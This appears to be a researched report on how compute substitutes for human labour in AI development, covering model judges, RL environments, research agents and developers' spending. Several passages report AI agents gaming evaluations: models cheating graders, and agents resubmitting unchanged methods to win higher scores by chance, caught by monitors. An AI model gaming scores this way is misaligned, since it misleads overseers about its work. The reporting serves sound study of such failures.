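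A judge's choice can also depend on which answer it reads first. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed, which doubles the compute. Banerjee and colleagues asked their judge about each pair 32 times, in random order, and took the majority vote. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of the votes on summaries agreed with the majority, so the labels were stable, though not necessarily correct.

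More votes can make a model judge worse. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging a judge's verdicts over 16 randomly sampled lines of reasoning lowered its agreement with people from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%. Using a larger judge worked better, raising agreement from 62.7% with the smallest PaLM 2 to 78.0% with the largest. Human annotators agreed with each other only 73% to 77% of the time on this dataset, which left little room to measure further improvement.

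### Current practice

Lambert says that models have largely taken over writing demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because they now write better answers than most people can produce in bulk. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still write the tests and establish the correct answers.

Developers collect comparisons in different ways. DeepSeek had its V3 model judge the 66,000 pairs of answers behind R1's helpfulness scores. Nvidia mixes model feedback with human comparisons from Scale AI, a data vendor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving model judges nearly the same guidelines as human annotators, plus up to eight similar examples from a trusted set. According to Lambert, the largest developers regard their human comparisons as a major competitive advantage. He gives no figures, and the developers publish little about it, so his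 claim is weaker evidence than the technical reports.

Several researchers recommend dividing the work, with models labelling most pairs and people labelling the difficult ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, cites proofs that a small amount of good human data can correct a large amount of biased model data under certain conditions. Even *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which relies entirely on a model judge for its labels, presents itself as a way to cut research costs and not as a full replacement for human judgement.

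### The market for experts and training environments

Even with verifiable rewards, someone has to build the tasks. A training environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a copy of a shopping website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded.

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. One mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging service. SemiAnalysis reports that simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. That would come to several million dollars, although OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

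Specialised start-ups build many of these environments. Surge, Mercor and other companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now sell environments too, and AI developers are doing more of the work in-house. Interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. The graders need many rounds of revision before models stop finding ways to cheat. One researcher worried that contractors would use language models to do the job.

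Paying a lot for a task can make sense because training on it is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task cost $480, at 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. Using the task five times brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and it assumes four times as many attempts as the 16 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the total would be $600. In both cases, the compute costs about as much as the human work, and a badly designed task wastes both. Extra compute therefore raises demand for this kind of labour, at least until models can build good tasks themselves.

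Total spending is much less certain than the price of a task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found "minimal existing estimates of data spend by labs" and suggested building estimates from vendors' figures. Reuters reported in July 2025 that two vendors, Surge and Scale AI, had 2024 revenue of over $1 billion and $870 million respectively. Both companies are private and have more than one customer, so these figures are a better guide to the size of the market than to any one developer's budget.

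Estimates for environments differ even more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing, a venture capital firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and it expects growth of 3 to 5 times into 2026. Fivefold growth from $50 million would give only $250 million. The $1 billion figure comes from reported discussions and Wing's figure is an investor's estimate, so neither is strong evidence of actual spending. The prices per task are more reliable because several people gave the same range, though some of them were sellers.

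### Unpaid work in the training text

A developer's spending also leaves out most of the human work behind a language model, because the developer did not employ the people who wrote the web pages the model was trained on. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute, with no time for research or revision, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

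Paying people to write the training text would cost about $2.14 per thousand words, or roughly $26 billion for 15 trillion tokens. For every model studied, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much. The assumptions are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

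One objection to this estimate is that nobody would pay this much. Most of the authors wrote for other reasons, and a developer that had to pay them would use far less text and repeat it more often during training. Some publishers and platforms now sell licences to their text, but most training text still comes from people who receive nothing. So the estimate is better read as a measure of the work involved than as a forecast of what text would cost in a market.

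A developer's accounts include human work only if the developer paid for it. They therefore show labour costs falling when a model replaces paid annotators. When synthetic text replaces free web pages, compute costs rise and labour costs stay the same, even though the new model depends on less human writing. Spending figures also make compute look like a larger share of a model's inputs than it would if the writers of those pages had been paid.

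Routine work by paid annotators has almost certainly shrunk relative to the amount of training it supports, and much of the remaining demand has moved to harder tasks. It is less clear whether total hours of paid annotation have fallen. Spending on human data may well have grown, but $1,000 buys hundreds of comparisons from crowdworkers or perhaps one or two expert tasks, so spending can rise while hours fall. Developers and vendors do not generally publish the figures on hours worked that would settle the question.

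## Automated search and experimentation

Researchers cost more than annotators and are harder to replace, because much of their work is deciding what to try. They change a network's design, train it, look at the score and choose the next change. Computation can replace some of this work, either with a program that tries thousands of variants, most of them bad, or with a language model that picks a few dozen sensible ones. Developers began with large blind searches and now rely increasingly on language models.

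### Neural architecture search

The "meta-learning" that Hwang described in 2018 was mostly neural architecture search, in which a program designs networks. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started the modern version with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small network, the controller, writes a design as a list of choices, such as the size of the filters in each layer. The program trains the network that the list describes and measures its accuracy R on held-back data. After a batch of m designs, it adjusts the controller's parameters in the direction

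(1/m) × Σ (R_k − b) × ∇ log P(design k)

P is the probability the controller gave to design k, ∇ log P is the direction that would make that design more likely, and b is the average accuracy of recent designs. Designs with above-average accuracy become more likely, and the controller then proposes another batch. DeepSeek later applied much the same idea to answers instead of designs when training R1-Zero.

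Each proposal requires a training run to find out how good the design is. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours. The results were competitive with human designs on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), used 450 GPUs at once to train 20,000 networks, then trained the best 250 for longer to find the best one.

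Later methods stopped poor candidates early or let all candidates share one set of parameters, which reduced the compute needed for a search to roughly that of fully training a single network. But it was unclear how much the learned controller contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared it with picking designs at random and stopping the bad ones early. On Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with the 56.3 reported for ENAS, a leading method with a trained controller. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS, a newer method, still did better than this simple random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. With shared parameters added, random search gave the best result of any search method on Penn Treebank.

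Random search does well whenever good designs are reasonably common. The chance that at least one of n random designs falls in the best 5% is

1 − 0.95^n

which is already 95% after 60 draws. This is only useful if the best 5% are good, and that depends on which designs the program is allowed to consider. For the language task, each candidate was a repeating unit with eight nodes, and each node took its input from an earlier node and applied one of four standard functions. That allows about 2.6 billion different units, but people had chosen the functions and decided how the units would fit together, and they had excluded an enormous number of networks that would never have worked.

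The early searches saved less human thought than their results suggested. They compared many similar designs automatically, but researchers still supplied the ideas that made those designs similar and mostly good. Similarly, the random version of AutoAugment worked because engineers had already written the list of sensible image changes.

### The loop of a research agent

A language model can propose changes that nobody listed in advance. It can edit any part of a program, read an error message or borrow a method from a paper. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. A research agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out all four and chooses its next idea based on the analysis. Like the old controller,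 it proposes something, receives a result and tries again, but it needs far fewer attempts to find something useful because it starts with a great deal of knowledge from its training text.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is fairly close to the older kind of search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes modified versions. An evaluator, normally supplied by the user, runs and scores each version, and the good ones join the population. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that differ from the current best so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

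DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models. DeepMind reported that the new routine ran 23% faster on average than the existing one and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. It also said that such work now took days of automated trials instead of weeks of expert effort. DeepMind made all of these measurements on its own systems, so outsiders cannot easily check them. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, and the routine can be reused.

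People still have to set up the problem. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer begins by writing instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The other uses that *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists, such as data-centre scheduling and circuit design, also have results that a computer can score.

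### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and repeats. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

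The 52-times speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speedup of a real training run. Comparisons between models on the same code are more informative, and they show very fast improvement. The comparison with humans is weaker because it gives the time a person needs to reach a 4-times speedup, but not the speedup a person could reach in a week. Anthropic designed the task, ran it and reported the results for its own models.

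### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic described agents that worked on the more open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

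A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed methods for training a small open model. Each method was used to train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and code, and continued for up to 48 hours.

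The score for each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

with 1 as a perfect score. The program then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by fixing one test and ignoring the others. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and a monitor blocked training data copied from a stronger model.

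The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and on each of these the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. By then, five agents at about $4 an hour each would have spent around $130 on model use, excluding GPU time, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

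The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the top score also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The unseen benchmark makes it unlikely that luck explains the main result. Chen and colleagues describe the human comparison as evidence for dividing the work, with people refining what the agents find.

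The agents did not seem to need a human idea to start from, since 30 runs that began with one did about as well as 30 that began without. Knowledge of earlier human work may have mattered more. In a single test, removing the literature survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents also stayed close to published methods, and 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy built on the same basic approach.

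The last experiment was closer to a real developer's work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours finding training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The best dataset it found raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. That dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, a hundredth or less of what some published training recipes use, so in this case the search may have reduced the need for collected data as well as labour. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that measured its success.

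### Separating research judgement from coding

An agent that does well at a research task may have chosen good experiments or may just have written good code quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, try to measure only the choice of experiments. Their benchmark has eight tasks in AI development, such as selecting training text for a small language model. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them.

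The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Two monitors check the messages between them. One rejects descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other removes the Coder's opinions and any scores on the hidden test data. Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total.

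Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job under the same conditions and without AI help. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main result is the compute multiplier,

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

to reach the same score. Two runs seldom finish with equal scores, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert's best score after 40 hours is one that the model had already reached after 20, the multiplier is 2, and better choices have done the work of a doubled experimental budget. If the model needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had passed after 10, the multiplier is 0.25. (Models far from human level go through an intermediate comparison with another model, since a direct one would say little.)

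The table shows some of the 20 models in the main comparison, each run at high or maximum reasoning effort if it had such a setting. Opus and Fable are from Anthropic, and the GPT models are from OpenAI.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
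| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | – | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Four of these models have multipliers above 1, but only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, because the intervals for the other three extend below 1. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because it compares the average of their runs with the best human attempt. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including GPU time, and $9,123 with a human expert.

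The multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The multiplier can grow faster than final scores because scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much sooner. Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half their compute, but finished only 14% ahead. Developers with limited GPUs still benefit from the saving, but research results are not improving as fast as the multiplier.

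Separating the two roles doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it performed both roles itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

### Thinking in place of experiments

A researcher who thinks longer may avoid running a useless experiment. A model's thinking also uses compute, so *TasteVal* can test whether compute used for reasoning replaces compute used for experiments. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely, often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and listed in advance the signs that would make it stop an experiment. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was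 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

If we take 1.38 at face value, the extra thinking cost more than it saved on these tasks. The costs in the paper imply that it added roughly $140 to a run. It produced the same result after 29 GPU-hours instead of 40, which saves about $28 at the paper's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. But the cost of thinking about an experiment need not grow with the experiment's size. With 100 GPUs instead of one, saving the same 11 hours would be worth about $2,750. The extra thinking would break even at around five GPUs if the proportional saving stays the same in larger experiments, which nobody has tested.

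Thinking can replace an experiment completely only if the model can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, while random variation in training puts the lowest possible error at about 0.21 or a little higher. Models have closed about half of the gap between these. A good model can therefore already skip some experiments, but still has to run many others to learn their results.

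Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or just random variation. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An AI judge found no entirely new component in the models' 540 final submissions, only known methods that the models had tuned, combined or modified. The human submissions contained nothing entirely new either, which may be due more to the tasks than to the researchers.

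The models' results also depended on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice data for four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never had to work without a score, so we don't know how much their results would have fallen.

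### Research without a score

Much research starts without a score to optimize. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike those it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

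The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents abandoned most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual inputs, found that they failed, and argued that no such method would work. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.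 When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents qualified their claims instead of starting again.

To check whether the software around the model might have caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test its main idea properly.

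Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they already doubted AI would soon improve itself rapidly. Models have also improved, and Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on *TasteVal*. A repeat might turn out differently. Still, Opus 4.8's clear failure here is striking, because the same model, when given a score to improve, came close to the best experts on *TasteVal* and ran a successful search for Chen and colleagues.

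### Which tasks computation replaces

The most likely explanation is the cost of checking ideas. A model can produce ideas for almost nothing, so a search is affordable when testing them is also cheap. Training the 150 methods in one of Chen and colleagues' searches took about 75 GPU-hours, or a few hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices. If judging each method had required a day of an expert's time at the $150 an hour they paid, the bill would have been $180,000, and no agent could have repeated the loop every half hour. Cheap scoring also compensates for poor judgement, because a bad idea wastes only one run, whereas without a score the agent has to recognise bad ideas itself.

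The pattern across research tasks mostly follows this, though the boundaries are rough.

| Research task | How someone checks it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning code or settings towards a fixed score | A program, within minutes or hours | Largely replaced |
| Writing and debugging experimental code | The code runs and passes tests, then a person may review it | Largely replaced |
| Running experiments | Logs and error messages | Replaced in small experiments, sped up in large ones |
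| Choosing the next experiment on a set problem | The score it leads to | Sped up, and replaced on some small tasks |
| Interpreting results | Repeated runs, then expert judgement | Sped up |
| Choosing the problem and how to measure success | Whether the work proves useful, often much later | Mostly human |

People are still needed even where automation has largely replaced their labour. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and human review of that code has become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring very large training runs still involves rules of thumb and quick interventions, and that there is little evidence about how well AI can help.

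AI models may soon supply the research judgement that now comes from humans. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had ended, preferred the model's proposal to the human's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This sample favoured the models because it contained only human mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

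*When AI builds itself* argues that human judgement matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from small improvements of the kind that agents now make well. The history of the field gives this argument some support. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that narrow gains, on benchmarks of AI research, could come without broad gains on economically valuable tasks. They also warn that if agents can help with only some parts of research, a shortage of human labour could still hold back progress.

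Automating tasks that are hard to check is also risky. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can detect a failed speedup by timing the program, but they might not discover a flaw in an argument that a model is safe until much later.

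A reliable automatic judge of research would change this, as DeepSeek's proof checker did for mathematics, because developers could use its verdicts to train agents. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and the rejections don't show that this one could recognise good research.

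## How much computation, data and staff AI developers use

If AI developers are replacing labour with computation on a large scale, they should be using more compute per researcher, spending a larger share of their research budgets on compute, and using more of that compute to run AI agents. Developers publish little about this. The best figures come from stock-market filings, leaked accounts and company announcements, and most can be explained in more than one way.

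### Spending on compute and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish more detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI combined these accounts with press reports about Anthropic to break down each company's spending, in millions of dollars.

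| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

MiniMax spent three times as much on research compute as on its entire staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. Staff therefore made up 25% of combined spending on the two at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are below Cottier's figure of one third, but this doesn't show that the share has fallen. The staff figures include everyone from researchers to salespeople, which raises the share, while pay is probably lower in Shanghai and Beijing than in San Francisco, which lowers it.

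Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic are out of date because they rely on projections that the press reported in December 2025. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to list its shares. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies costs of about $12.65 billion, 30% above Epoch AI's total. Part of the gap may be depreciation, which the projected losses left out.

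The same filing shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from at least $1.20 billion. The split is partly the outlet's own calculation, because Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

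Compute fell from about 70% of Anthropic's operating costs to 53%, mainly, it seems, because sales and marketing costs rose sixteenfold. Part of that rise came from the cut Anthropic pays cloud companies when they resell Claude. Compute's share of operating costs can therefore change a lot without any change in how the company does research, so spending on research and development (R&D) alone is a better basis for comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's R&D spending rose about fivefold, close to the rise in its estimate of research compute. If the fivefold figure covers all R&D costs, compute's share of them barely changed.

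The main source for OpenAI is a set of audited accounts leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron. The Financial Times independently verified them, according to Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Using these accounts, Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If those payments were for compute, which seems likely, compute made up at least 55% of OpenAI's R&D spending that year.

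Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that research compute cost around $5 billion in 2024, or 64% of that year's R&D spending. This leaves 36% for staff and everything else, which is close to Cottier's estimate of a third. The lower figure of 55% for 2025 does not show a decline, because it counts only compute supplied by Microsoft.

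### What a share of spending measures

Under certain conditions, an input's share of research spending equals its output elasticity, which is the percentage by which research output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. (This is not the same as the elasticity of substitution, σ.)

Suppose a developer spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, and no other mix would produce the same research for less. The last dollar spent on compute must then produce as much research as the last dollar spent on staff, or the developer could save money by changing the mix. Suppose also that doubling both inputs doubles the output. Then 1% more of both costs $1 million and produces 1% more research. Compute accounts for $0.6 million of that spending and, because each extra dollar is equally productive, for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% increase in research. Compute's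 elasticity is therefore 0.6, the same as its share of spending.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the general result. Let R be research output, X the amount of an input and p its price. The extra research from one more unit of the input is ∂R/∂X. In the cheapest mix, p = μ × ∂R/∂X, with the same number μ for every input, so that

share of spending = pX / Σ pX = (∂R/∂X) × X / Σ (∂R/∂X) × X = (∂R/∂X) × X / R

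where each sum covers all the inputs. The last step holds because, when doubling every input doubles output, the sum at the bottom equals R. The final expression is the definition of the elasticity.

Developers may not be free to choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Anthropic says that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. If a developer cannot buy all the compute it wants at the current price, another dollar spent on compute would produce more research than another dollar spent on staff, so compute's elasticity is higher than its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative in such cases because they reflect what the company believes about the value of each input.

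The result also applies only to small changes. We can use a share of 60% to estimate the effect of 1% more compute, but not the effect of ten times as much compute with the same researchers.

### The compute share as a sign of automation

Chan and colleagues propose that developers report their compute share,

compute share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

where total spending includes labour, compute and everything else. They rate its feasibility as high, since companies already track R&D costs for budgets and taxes and can easily separate compute from pay. They rate it as only moderately sensitive, because it reveals the structure of a budget without exposing specific techniques. Governments could collect the figures confidentially and publish totals for the whole industry.

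They expect the compute share to rise as AI systems take over work from staff, but point out that larger training runs, higher compute prices or waste can also raise it. The table shows how three changes would affect the compute share of a hypothetical developer that employs 100 researchers at $500,000 each and spends $50 million on compute.

| | Researchers | Staff cost | Experiments and training | Running AI agents | Compute share |
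|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | $50M | $50M | 0 | 50% |
| Experiments and training four times as large | 100 | $50M | $200M | 0 | 80% |
| Compute 40% more expensive | 100 | $50M | $70M | 0 | 58% |
| Agents do the work of half the staff | 50 | $25M | $50M | $25M | 75% |

The compute share rises most when a company runs larger experiments and training runs while the same 100 people do the same jobs. It rises less when agents replace half of a company's staff, so an outsider who saw only the compute share would wrongly pick the first company as the more automated one.

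Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how the company uses its compute, which would separate the cost of agents from the cost of training. They mention a broader measure too, Trammell's network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Spending on cloud computing, for example, pays for chips and electricity, but also indirectly for the wages of the people who design the chips and build the data centres.

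### Growth in staff, chips and data

Headcounts would also help distinguish between the rows of that table. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year from 2023 to 2025. Whitfill and Wu found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If developers' own compute grew at that rate, compute per employee would rise by 10% to 65% a year.

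The compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could have grown much faster or slower than the world's total AI compute, since together they used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The headcounts have a similar weakness because they include sales, legal and support staff. In their own calculations, Cunningham and colleagues round both growth rates to a factor of 3, which would mean that compute per person did not change.

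The rule about shares makes it possible to combine these rates. Growth in research effort is the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending and measured in logarithms. If compute has a 65% share and grows 3.3 times a year, and staff have a 35% share and grow 2.5 times, research effort grows by a factor of

3.3^0.65 × 2.5^0.35 = 3.0

a year. With equal shares the answer would be 2.9, so for this purpose it hardly matters that the shares are uncertain. They would matter much more if one input grew far faster than the other.

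Compute per person can also rise while compute's share of the budget stays the same or falls. Chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year, so 3.3 times as much capacity cost only about 2.2 times as much. Staff numbers grew about as fast as that cost, or faster. These are averages for the whole market, however, and Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8 times in a year.

Headcounts can rise even when automation is succeeding. Chan and colleagues note that people may become more valuable before a process is fully automated, because they do the remaining steps that limit the pace of the whole process. A developer whose agents write most of its code might hire more researchers to decide what the agents should work on.

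There is much less information about data. Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of training datasets at 2.4 times a year, but this figure does not separate gathered data from synthetic data. Spending on data is even less certain.

### How developers divide their research compute

The final training runs for released models use only a small part of a developer's research compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these runs took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

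Denain and Wu checked whether this was peculiar to OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai publish most of their models as well as their accounts, so the researchers could estimate the cost of each final run and compare the total with the companies' research compute spending. They converted FLOP to dollars with

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2.25 per GPU-hour, it costs $2.5 million. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 plausible for most training, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

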